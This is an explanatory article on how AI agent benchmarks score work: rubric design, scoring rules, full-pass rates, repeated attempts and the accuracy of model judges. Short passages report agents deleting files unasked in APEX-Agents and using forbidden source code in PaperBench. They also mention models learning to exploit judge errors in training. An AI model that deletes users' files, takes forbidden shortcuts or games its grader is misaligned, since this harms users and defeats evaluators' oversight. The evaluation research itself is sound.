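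Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that grading only the finished work overestimates an agent's reliability, which follows if the missed steps matter. Many of the process criteria test whether the agent followed the skill, including whether it went through the named phases in order. An agent that produced sound work another way disobeyed its instructions but isn't necessarily unreliable. The strict process scores also depend heavily on the judge. On a sample of 50 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 26% with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 8% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, although the ranking of the three models compared stayed the same.

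### One wrong input in a valuation memo

Dependent steps create a problem for any of these designs. Suppose a client has an offer of $18 a share for a company and asks whether to accept it. The agent has to value the company from next year's cash flow, which it assumes will then grow by 4% a year forever:

company value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

A company has $200 million of debt and 50 million shares. The correct discount rate, which is the yearly return that investors require, is 10%. The agent takes 9% from an outdated draft but does everything else properly.

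| Step | Gold output | Agent's memo | Matches the gold output | Follows from the agent's earlier figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Next year's cash flow | $60 million | $60 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Discount rate | 10% | 9% | No | No |
| 3. Company value | $1,000 million | $1,200 million | No | Yes |
| 4. Value per share | $16 | $20 | No | Yes |
| 5. Recommendation | Accept | Reject | No | Yes |

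If each step has one criterion that requires the figure in the gold output, the agent with the wrong rate also fails all three later criteria because of that error, and scores 20%. Another agent that read both inputs correctly but had no idea how to value a company would score 40%, so the rubric would rank it above the agent that misread one cell.

Examiners in schools solve this by carrying the error forward, which means marking each later step against the student's own earlier figures. The last column of the table does this, and the agent gets 80%. A criterion for step 3 could read:

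> The memo divides next year's cash flow by the discount rate it has stated minus 4%, and calculates the result correctly.

The judge can no longer just look for $1,000 million. It has to find the agent's discount rate and redo the division, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. The agent also has to show its working in the memo.

A score of 80% is too high for a memo that advises the client to reject a good offer. The rubric could instead grade method and result separately in steps 3 to 5, for a total of eight criteria including the two for inputs. The agent would meet the cash flow criterion and the three method criteria, and score 50%. That seems about right for work with a sound method and a useless conclusion. If a memo must meet every criterion to pass, this one fails under all three rubrics, so carrying errors forward changes only the partial credit.

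PaperBench comes close to this solution because it gives credit for correct code even when the results don't match. By contrast, if steps 2 to 5 formed one JobBench chain, an agent that used the wrong discount rate would lose credit for the whole chain, but it would lose no more than it would for any other mistake in those steps.

### What graders gain from the steps

Step-level criteria make failures easier to diagnose. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) grades each task on an average of 27.25 checkpoints, because pass-or-fail grading gives the same zero to an agent that achieved nothing and one that did most of the work but missed a final check. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment banking, criticises the short rubrics of the banking tasks in APEX-Agents for a similar reason. When an agent gives the wrong price-to-earnings ratio for Kenvue, the single verdict doesn't show whether it misread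 the share price, the earnings or both.

More outcome criteria would help, but some weaknesses show up only in the agent's trajectory. In SkillForgeBench, the process criteria fall into three categories: following the workflow, staying within scope, and verifying the work. Verification was the weakest category for every model except GLM-5.2, which did worse on scope. Opus 4.8 met all applicable verification criteria on 50.1% of tasks, and Haiku 4.5 did so on 11.5%. A developer who sees this knows to work on getting agents to check their own output.

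Partial credit also helps in training. Without it, a model that never completes a task scores zero on every attempt, so it can't learn which attempts were better. Vidgen and colleagues suggest using the share of criteria met as the training reward, because it gives credit for partial progress.

Perhaps the best reason to look at trajectories is that a good result can hide bad conduct. Agents deleted files in 36 of the 30,720 runs in APEX-Agents, although no prompt asked for a deletion. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of these runs. An agent could produce a correct valuation and still have deleted the client's records. PaperBench lets agents browse the web but forbids them to use the original researchers' code, since copied code could meet the rubric. A program searched the agents' logs for forbidden addresses and flagged runs for human review, after which Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of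 646 runs.

A judge can detect some unsafe conduct from the final state alone. Of the 721 criteria in ShellBench, 381 are about safety, and an agent has to meet these as well as the criteria for correctness. For example, the judge can check whether the agent kept private information out of an email reply by reading the email. The judge needs the trajectory when a harmful step doesn't change the final state, as when an agent reads a confidential file it had no reason to open.

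### Other routes, empty motions and cost

Professionals often reach the same result in different ways, and a process criterion can turn one expert's habit into a requirement. In one task from TheAgentCompany, the agent must summarize project statistics, and opening the analytics page earns 1 of the 5 points. An agent that collected the same statistics from another page and shared them correctly would earn the other 4 points, but its score would be only 40% because it missed a checkpoint. The prompt does tell the agent to use the analytics page, so the requirement is at least explicit. TheAgentCompany also restores full credit if a grader misjudges an intermediate step and therefore gives a sound deliverable no credit. OSWorld 2.0 avoids much of this difficulty by comparing the final state with all the checkpoints, in no fixed order.

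The opposite error is to reward steps that don't lead to a result. Another task in TheAgentCompany is to set up a database server. Downloading the code earns 1 of 6 points, though the download alone is no use to someone who needs a server. PaperBench offers some evidence that code that looks right often doesn't produce the right results. Starace and colleagues made a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only whether the code looks right, without running it. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on this version, and its scores there correlated only weakly with its scores on the full benchmark (0.48, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

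Grading steps also takes a lot of time and money. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write with one of the original paper's authors, and grading one submission cost about $66 with the o3-mini model as judge. The version that grades only the code cost about $10 per submission. The coding trajectories that Peng and colleagues studied averaged 49,400 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read), compared with 7,100 for research reports, and even the best judges were less accurate on the trajectories. If the judge in APEX-Agents had read a trajectory of that length for each of its 125,000 verdicts, it would have processed about 6 billion tokens, whereas the agents' final answers averaged fewer than 500 tokens each.

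### Why the judge in APEX-Agents doesn't see the trajectory

Vidgen and colleagues give a different reason for withholding the trajectory. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is also one of the agents on the leaderboard, and models sometimes favour their own output, which is called self-preference. A trajectory contains many pages of an agent's reasoning in its own style, so withholding it gives the judge fewer cues for recognising its own work. Vidgen and colleagues add that self-preference can be weaker when the judge applies specific criteria than when it rates something vague like helpfulness.

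This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the final answer also has a style. A judge from a company with no model in the test would address the risk more directly, and could read the trajectories. In SkillForgeBench, GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks and served as the judge. Li, Zhou and colleagues left all GPT models out of the test because the tasks might have suited them. The drawback is that the results don't cover some of the most widely used models.

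Judging the finished work rather than the agent's steps suits APEX-Agents, whose criteria describe what that work must contain. It lets agents take any route to the answer and keeps grading cheap. But the judge can't give credit for a sound method unless the deliverable shows it, and can penalise bad conduct only if it appears in the log of changes and a criterion forbids it. Vidgen and colleagues counted deleted files in a separate analysis.

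## How verdicts on criteria become a score

After a judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, a benchmark needs a rule to turn the verdicts into a number. Different rules can give the same work very different scores and change which agent ranks first.

### One memo under three rules

Suppose the rubric for the force majeure memo has four criteria with points attached. Three describe what the memo should contain, and the last describes a fault.

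| Criterion | Points | True of the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the supplier cannot invoke the clause | +10 | Yes |
| States that the tariff raises total costs by 12% | +6 | No |
| States the 20% threshold | +4 | Yes |
| Cites a court decision that does not exist | −5 | Yes |

OpenAI's HealthBench has criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. As *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out, the score is the sum of the points for every criterion that holds, faults included, divided by the sum of the positive points alone:

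HealthBench score = (10 + 4 − 5) ÷ (10 + 6 + 4) = 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a rule that is common when developers train models on rubrics. A model earns the points for a fault by avoiding it, and the denominator includes the points for every criterion:

training score = (10 + 4 + 0) ÷ (10 + 6 + 4 + 5) = 14 ÷ 25 = 0.56

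Under an all-or-nothing rule, the memo scores 0, because it lacks the cost calculation and contains the fault. Other versions of the memo show how the rules differ:

| Version of the memo | HealthBench rule | Training rule | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memo above | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0 |
| The same memo without the invented decision | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0 |
| All three required points, plus the invented decision | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 |
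| A blank page | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Only the invented decision | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| All three required points and no fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The HealthBench and training rules always rank answers to the same task in the same order. For this rubric, the training score is 0.2 + 0.8 × the HealthBench score. Averages over many tasks can still differ, because the training rule gives a blank answer a higher score when a rubric has more penalties. In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, all the weights were positive, so the two rules would give identical scores.

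Rubrics without penalties can also give credit for doing nothing. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests agents on questions about large spreadsheets and grades their answers against a total of 791 unweighted criteria. Many criteria forbid a particular error, and others apply only if the answer includes a certain item, so a blank answer would meet 263 of the 791, or 33%. The paper instead ranks agents by how often their answers meet every criterion in a rubric, which a blank answer never would because it fails at least one criterion in each.

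Sources differ on when to round negative scores up to zero. The pseudocode in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* rounds each reply's score before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official procedure as averaging the replies' scores first and then limiting the average to between 0 and 1. If one reply scores −0.25 and another 0.45, the pseudocode gives 0.225, while the official procedure gives 0.10 because it lets a harmful reply cancel some of the credit for a good one.

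### Rubric length and the full-pass rate

Most benchmarks of professional work report one or both of these figures:

mean rubric score = average over all tasks of (criteria met ÷ criteria in the rubric)

full-pass rate = tasks with every criterion met ÷ all tasks

With weighted criteria, points replace the counts in the first formula. The second depends heavily on the length of the rubrics. If an agent meets each criterion with probability p, independently of the others, it fully passes a task with n criteria with probability pⁿ. For an agent that meets 90% of criteria, this gives:

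| Criteria in the rubric | Chance of a full pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 35 | 2.5% |

An agent would have to meet 84% of the criteria to pass half its tasks in full if each rubric had four criteria, but 98% if each had thirty-five. A low full-pass rate may therefore reflect long rubrics as much as poor work, and comparing two benchmarks' rates makes little sense without knowing how long their rubrics are.

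In practice, criteria are rarely independent. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, publishes a benchmark called LAB that gives credit only when an agent meets every criterion. LawNext's *Some thoughts on Harvey's launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task in which the agent reviews a company's contracts before a $458 million acquisition. The rubric has 57 criteria but covers only nine legal issues, an average of about six criteria per issue. An agent that overlooks an issue will probably fail all the criteria for it. If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each criterion and the criteria are all independent, its chance of meeting all 57 is 0.2%. If the agent always meets or fails the criteria for an issue together, the rubric is equivalent to nine independent criteria, and the chance is 39%.

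Differences in difficulty between tasks have the same effect. Suppose an agent meets 99% of criteria on four-fifths of its tasks and 54% on the rest. Its mean score is still 90%, but with thirty-five criteria per task it fully passes about 56% of tasks instead of 2.5%. Correlation raises the full-pass rate for a given mean score because it concentrates the failures in fewer tasks. If criteria were perfectly correlated, the number of criteria per task would not affect the full-pass rate.

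Results on Harvey's private tasks show both effects. Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on November 19, 2026 in *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a version of the benchmark by the evaluation company Vals AI. It met 96.3% of the criteria but fully passed only 27.1% of the tasks. The rubrics have 44 to 90 criteria, with a median of 55, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* by Artificial Analysis, another company that tests AI models. If the agent's chance of missing each criterion had been independent of the others, it would have passed about 13% of tasks with 55 criteria, and 19% even if every rubric had only 44. Its actual pass rate was higher, so its failures were evidently concentrated in some of the tasks. But it still failed most tasks while missing an average of only about two criteria in 55.

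### Repeated attempts on APEX-Agents

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so Vidgen and colleagues ran every agent eight times on each of the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents. Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that pass, which estimates the chance that a single attempt at a randomly chosen task will succeed. Pass@k is the chance of at least one pass in k attempts, and Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts pass. If an agent passes c of its n attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are

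Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An agent that passes four of its eight attempts has a Pass@1 of 50%. For two attempts, Pass@2 is 1 − 6/28 = 79% and Pass^2 is 6/28 = 21%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. In January 2026, the results were:

| Model | Pass@1 (95% interval) | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Mean score |
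|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% (20.7–27.3) | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% (19.8–26.2) | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% (15.5–21.3) | 34.0% | 8.8% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% (15.7–21.1) | 37.3% | 6.5% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% (15.4–21.3) | 31.0% | 7.7% | 32.9% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% (12.8–17.7) | 32.9% | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% (3.3–6.1) | 11.5% | 1.2% | 14.5% |
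| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% (2.9–5.2) | 14.4% | 0.3% | 11.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash passed 13.4% of the tasks in all eight attempts, 23.3% in some attempts and 63.3% in none. On the tasks it passed only some of the time, it succeeded in about 45% of attempts. If it had a 24% chance of passing each task, it would have passed 89% of them at least once and almost none all eight times. Most of its failures therefore came from tasks it consistently failed, though inconsistency also lowered its score a good deal.

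Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same Pass@1, but Opus passed more tasks on all eight attempts (Pass^8), while Gemini passed more on at least one of the eight (Pass@8). Pass@8 is relevant if someone can easily recognise the one good answer among eight, as a programmer can by running tests. A client with eight different valuations has no such test. An agent that prepares the same report every week without review needs a high Pass^8. Vidgen and colleagues treat Pass@8 as a rough ceiling on what the agents can do and Pass^8 as a measure of consistency.

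Gemini 3 Flash had a mean score of 39.5%, but most of its runs met either all the criteria or none. It met none in 40.3% of runs, met all of them in 24.0%, and hit the step limit in 3.2%. If the runs that hit the limit count as zero, it must have met a little under half the criteria on average in the remaining 32.6%. Here too, success varied by task. If the agent had had an independent 39.5% chance of meeting each criterion, it would have passed at most 14% of the tasks, even though 92 of them have only one criterion.

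Benchmarks also differ in how they count attempts that never finish. On APEX-Agents, an attempt that exceeds the step limit counts as a failure, and 29.8% of Kimi K2 Thinking's runs ended this way. In GDP.xlsx, Garre and colleagues exclude attempts that exceed an hour. An agent that runs out of time in a fifth of its attempts and passes 30% of the others would score 30% if the unfinished attempts are excluded and 24% if they count as failures. Excluding attempts that end because the model's provider crashed seems fair, but a client would still count a report that never arrived as a failure.

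### How much of a difference is chance

The intervals in the table reflect that the 480 tasks are only a sample of those the experts could have written. Vidgen and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping. They drew 480 tasks at random from the benchmark, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated Pass@1. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the result varied.

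A simpler formula gives an upper limit on the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, for a pass rate p on N tasks:

standard error ≤ √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led GDP.xlsx with 38.3% on 70 tasks, so its standard error was at most 5.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, or up to 11 points here. For Gemini 3 Flash on APEX-Agents, the same formula gives an interval of 3.8 points each way, and bootstrapping gave 3.3. The bootstrapped interval is narrower because the eight attempts per task average out some of the luck in individual runs. But more attempts can't make up for a small number of tasks. With the 240 tasks in version 1.1, the APEX-Agents intervals would be about 1.4 times as wide.

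Two agents can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap slightly, but both agents did the same tasks, so their results can be compared task by task. Vidgen and colleagues did this with McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. Suppose agent A passes 40 tasks that B fails, and B passes 20 that A fails. If the agents were equally good, each of these 60 tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur only a little over 1% of the time.

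Eight agents form 28 pairs to compare. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two pairs would appear significantly different by chance even if all the agents were equal. Vidgen and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the differences judged significant. After the correction, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 were each significantly better than the other six agents, but not significantly different from each other (p = 0.56 before correction).

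These calculations treat the 480 tasks as independent, although they come from only 33 worlds. An agent that can't read one world's main spreadsheet may fail several tasks for that reason, so the true intervals are probably wider. If results within a world had a correlation of 0.05, the interval for Gemini 3 Flash would grow from 3.3 to about 4.3 points each way. Resampling whole worlds instead of single tasks would account for this correlation.

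### Rubrics and pairwise comparison in AA-Briefcase

A rubric score leaves out qualities that no criterion covers, and Artificial Analysis tries to capture some of them by combining rubrics with pairwise comparison. Its *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (June 2026) describes a private benchmark with 91 tasks in four projects, each lasting several simulated weeks. Agents must produce deliverables such as financial models and board presentations from nearly 2,000 source files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Many of these sources contradict each other.

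Artificial Analysis combines three kinds of grading into one rating. Judges mark each of the rubric's criteria as passed or failed, and they compare pairs of deliverables twice, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. The comparisons produce Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. On the usual scale, a player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games out of 11. To put the rubric results on the same scale, Artificial Analysis sets up synthetic matches between agents, and the agent with the better rubric result wins.

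At launch, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating and the highest rubric pass rate. It met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, or about three of the 91, and on 31 tasks no model met more than half the criteria. A full-pass rate this low is too low to rank agents well, because fully passing one more task would raise the leader's rate by a third. The share of criteria met separates them better. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported rubric pass rates of 56% for Fable 5, 51% for Kimi K3 and 41.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

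The same results show why one combined rating can be hard to interpret. Kimi K3 had a higher combined rating than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 1543 to 1501. It was well ahead on the rubric but behind on presentation, at 1471 to 1660. Someone who needs slides for a client meeting might prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, while someone who will redo the slides anyway has more reason to care about the rubric. Converting rubric results to matches also loses information. If a match records only the winner, an agent gains as much from beating its opponent by one criterion as by ten.

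In early December 2026, the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 1811, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1781. The intervals for the first two, about 10 points each way, overlap. On the usual rating scale, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of matches. Version 1.1 calculates ratings differently, so they aren't comparable with those from the summer. Ratings only compare agents with each other, so the rise of newer models to the top doesn't show whether they now complete 5% of the tasks or 50%.

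### When to require a full pass

A full-pass rate suits a reader who wants to know how often an agent's work needs no correction. Harvey gives this reason for its rule in its launch post, arguing that a report with eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete" (quoted in ClawdBytes' *Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026). A missing risk might change the price of the deal, and the client has no way of knowing that it is missing.

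The argument works only if every criterion is essential, as those in APEX-Agents are meant to be. In a rubric with 55 criteria, some failures will matter much less than others, and a lawyer could correct many of the minor ones in a minute. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports how many tasks an agent would pass if it could miss one or two criteria. It allows a fixed number rather than a percentage because a 5% allowance would permit twice as many misses on a rubric with 90 criteria as on one with 45.

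A full-pass rule also magnifies mistakes in the rubric. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its private tasks before Vals AI ran version 1.1. The 120 tasks have about 55 criteria each, so leaving those 17 in would have lowered a perfect agent's share of criteria met by only about 0.3 percentage points. But if each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks would have been impossible to pass.

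Partial credit is more useful for comparing agents on tasks that few of them can complete, and for tracking progress. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about professional documents, uses the full-pass rate to rank models and the mean rubric score to study their strengths and weaknesses. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), which Google DeepMind designed, has about 70 weighted criteria per task. Even an agent with a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would fully pass only about 3% of such tasks. The main score is therefore the weighted share of criteria met, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57%. This score covers only the harder criteria. Basic checks that any good model should pass are grouped separately, which should reduce the problem of easy credit.

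Partial credit can also help someone who plans to finish an agent's draft, but it is a poor estimate of the time saved. A valuation that meets nine of ten criteria may need one new sentence, or it may need a new financial model because the cash flows are wrong. Weights improve this estimate only if they reflect the work needed to fix each failure, but experts usually set them by importance.

### Hard gates

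Some faults should cancel credit for everything else. In the table of memos above, the HealthBench rule gives 0.75 to the memo with all three required points and an invented court decision, but only 0.70 to the memo with no invented decision that lacks the cost calculation, though any lawyer would rather receive the second. Doubling the penalty to 10 points, the most that HealthBench allows, would lower the first memo to 0.50 and rank the two correctly, but a memo that could get a lawyer sanctioned would still get half the credit. A hard gate would reduce its score to zero and leave the second memo at 0.70.

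Unlike an all-or-nothing rule, a gate can be combined with partial credit. In Artificial Analysis' version of AutomationBench, a test of office software workflows from the company Zapier, an agent gets zero for a task if it breaks anything it should have left alone. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed. An agent that does nothing also gets zero, because it completes no objectives. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark from the company Cognition, gives zero to code that fails any blocking check and a weighted score to all other code.

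A gate can change the ranking substantially. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* requires a full pass and also gives zero to any deliverable with a material hallucination, meaning a false statement about the case that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. In early December 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest share among the 15 leading entries, but scored only 8.9% because it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4% of the criteria with 0.03 hallucinations per task, and led with 20.8%. Muse Wonder Full beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 23.3% to 16.3% in Vals AI's version, which has no such gate, but lost by 13.1% to 15.0% in Artificial Analysis' version. The two versions also use different judges and harnesses, so the gate may not explain the whole reversal.

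The drawback is that a single false alarm loses an agent all credit for the task. Artificial Analysis has a second model re-examine every suspected hallucination before it counts, and minor ones don't affect the score. A gate also catches only the faults its check covers. This check compares the deliverable with the task's source documents and doesn't cover citations to case law, so it would miss the memo's invented court decision.

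It makes sense to combine a full pass with a gate on harmful actions when an agent will work unsupervised. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour workdays in different companies and counts a day as solved only if the agent fulfils every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models tested solved fewer than 20%.

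## How model judges apply a rubric and how often they err

Every scoring rule takes the judge's verdict on each criterion as given, but some of those verdicts are wrong. Marking a criterion as met when the work doesn't meet it is false credit, and marking it as unmet when the work does is false rejection. Some errors come from the judge model, and others from the software that prepares the judge's input.

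### From the deliverable to a verdict

An agent in APEX-Agents may leave behind a reply, an edited spreadsheet and several working files, so the grading software first has to find the output that each criterion covers. Vidgen and colleagues use a separate model, called an auxiliary judge, to read the criterion's grading target and pick the matching output. If the output is a file, a service called Reducto extracts its content. The main judge, Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning set to low, then grades the output against each criterion in a separate call, so the verdict on one criterion can't influence the next.

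By contrast, ShellBench's judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is itself an agent. It inspects the submitted files or the state of an application and grades one criterion per turn, without receiving the reference answer. If it finds a criterion ambiguous, the attempt doesn't pass.

A mistake in an early step, such as extracting a file's contents, can make the verdicts wrong however good the judge is. Shi and colleagues had a judge grade the reference answer to a financial memo task. It should have received full marks but scored 0.5, because the software had extracted the memo's text and tables but dropped the charts. The judge still marked the criteria about the charts as met, while writing in its explanation that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". Once Shi and colleagues added a vision model to read the charts, the reference answer scored 0.98. The judge also caught a real error in another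 model's memo, a bar that showed a loss as a gain, and that memo's score fell to 0.35.

The memo was the same both times, so the reference answer's low first score suggests that missing content can lower a score as well as raise it. In this case the judge's explanation revealed the problem, which is a good reason to read a sample of explanations before trusting the scores.

### Error rates in APEX-Agents

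To check their judge, Vidgen and colleagues took 60 tasks, 20 from each profession, with 249 criteria between them. Experts graded the work of three models on each task without seeing the judge's verdicts, which gave 747 labels for comparison:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: met | 208 | 4 |
| Experts: not met | 7 | 528 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 98.5% of the labels. It rejected 4 of the 212 criteria that the work met, a false rejection rate of 1.9%, and credited 7 of the 535 that the work didn't meet, a false credit rate of 1.3%.

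Even errors this rare add up when a pass requires every criterion. If the judge's errors are independent, fully correct work passes a rubric of n criteria with probability (1 − 0.019)ⁿ, which is about 93% for four criteria (the average in APEX-Agents) and 51% for thirty-five (the average in JobBench). Giving credit for a missed criterion affects the pass rate less. Work that misses one criterion passes by mistake 1.3% of the time, and work that misses two passes only if the judge errs twice.

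Judge errors therefore have little effect on the leaderboard. If the judge fails 7% of fully correct runs and passes between 0% and 1.3% of the others, a reported Pass@1 of 24.0%, like Gemini 3 Flash's in January 2026, would mean a true rate between 24.8% and 25.8%. Other agents would lose a similar proportion, so the ranking should hardly change. Vidgen and colleagues advise caution with differences below 1 percentage point.

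The false rejection rate is uncertain because it comes from only four errors. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the chance that correct work passes four criteria could be anywhere from 82% to 98%. Vidgen and colleagues also ran the judge on all 480 gold outputs, and it marked every criterion correctly. A rate of 1.9% would have produced about 37 wrong rejections. Gold outputs are probably easier to grade than agents' answers, because experts had already matched them to the rubric. Correct work phrased in an unexpected way is more likely to lose credit.

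The check also provides little evidence about how well the judge grades files. If the 60 tasks had the same mix as the whole benchmark, only about seven required a document, spreadsheet or presentation and so could have had the extraction problems that Shi and colleagues found.

### Long reports and coding trajectories

In June 2026, Peng and colleagues published RuVerBench, which tests judges on much longer work. Each of its 2,458 cases consists of an agent's output, one criterion and a human label. The output is a research report in 1,615 cases and a coding agent's trajectory in 843. Hired annotators and an internal group separately labelled all the cases, in about 500 hours of work, and agreed on 90.4% of them. Peng and colleagues settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

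The coding agents met 698 of the 843 criteria. A judge could therefore answer "met" every time, without reading anything, and be right in 83% of cases. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by using balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met criteria marked met + share of unmet criteria marked unmet)

The judge that always answers "met" gets ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, no better than tossing a coin. These are the results for 6 of the 18 judges, averaged over four categories of criteria:

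| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| People (average of the two groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge matched the human average on reports and scored about a point lower on trajectories. The two human groups differed widely on trajectories, where the hired annotators scored 94.8 and the internal group 86.2. The human averages are also somewhat inflated, because any answer both groups agreed on became the reference, even if both were wrong. Peng and colleagues had removed the roughly 6% of source criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the same judges would probably do worse on an ordinary rubric.

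Judges commonly made two kinds of mistake. They accepted partial evidence, as when one passed a table row that lacked several required fields. They also added requirements of their own. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that correctly described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, because the answer didn't call the filters a necessary safeguard.

Judges with similar scores often erred on different cases. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two judges' errors was 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on trajectories. GPT-5.4 was strict about trajectories and lenient about reports, and Opus 4.7 was the other way round. Replacing a benchmark's judge with an equally accurate one could therefore shift the benchmark's scores.

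Rewording the judge's instructions doesn't reliably help. When Peng and colleagues told judges to accept only explicit and complete evidence, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points on trajectories, while Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2.

### One criterion or a whole rubric per call

Giving the judge one criterion at a time is expensive when the work is long, because it has to reread all of the work for every verdict. Peng and colleagues used a fifth of the cases to test whether six judges could handle several criteria in one call. On research reports, the change in balanced accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding trajectories, every judge did worse once a call contained four or five criteria. GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two criteria per call and 35.4 with five, which left it at roughly the accuracy of guessing.

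These figures are noisy, since a fifth of the coding cases would include only about 30 unmet criteria. Badly formatted replies may also account for part of the drop, because Peng and colleagues replaced any verdict they couldn't read with a random one. But drops this large and widespread are unlikely to be due to chance.

A judge seems able to apply a whole rubric at once when the work is shorter. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), agents read proposals for changes to software such as Linux and Kubernetes, and list the flaws they find with a fix for each. Each judge receives the list and the entire rubric, about 30 criteria on average, in a single call. Its verdicts match a person's about as often as two people's verdicts match each other. The amount of evidence a judge has to search probably affects its accuracy more than the number of criteria does.

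*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, by the RAND researchers Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), argues against splitting rubrics at all. They compared five ways of having a model grade expert-marked work, including argumentative essays and answers to biology questions. Putting the whole rubric in one prompt reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with their baseline graders, while splitting it into separate criteria consistently did worse. But they measured error against an expert's overall mark, such as a 4 out of 5, and a judge can be right about every part of an essay and still miss that mark if the expert combined the parts differently. They also used older models, such as GPT-4.1. Their result is a reason for caution about building an overall judgment from many small verdicts, but it applies less to benchmarks like APEX-Agents, where the criteria define the score.

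### Unstable verdicts and majority votes

A language model's output is partly random, so a model judge can grade the same work differently each time. Shi and colleagues gave their production judge three byte-identical copies of one output, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. A programmatic check gave all three the same score.

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) ran five judges three times on the same cases to measure how often their verdicts changed. On health conversations from HealthBench, two runs of GPT-6 Luna gave different verdicts 8.6% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5, with its randomness setting at zero, never changed its verdict. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, because it can repeat the same mistake every time.

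Developers can reduce random errors by asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. If a judge is right with probability p on each call, the majority of three calls is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.8, this gives 90%. For p = 0.4, it gives 35%, so voting lowers accuracy when the judge is usually wrong.

Peng and colleagues found both effects. Voting added at most 4.5 points on trajectories and 1.2 on reports, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. But GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points on trajectories with nine votes. On about a fifth of the coding criteria, most of its nine runs were wrong, so the majority vote was wrong too, whereas a single call got 10.5% of those criteria right. Consistent errors like these are especially harmful in training, where a model can learn to exploit them.

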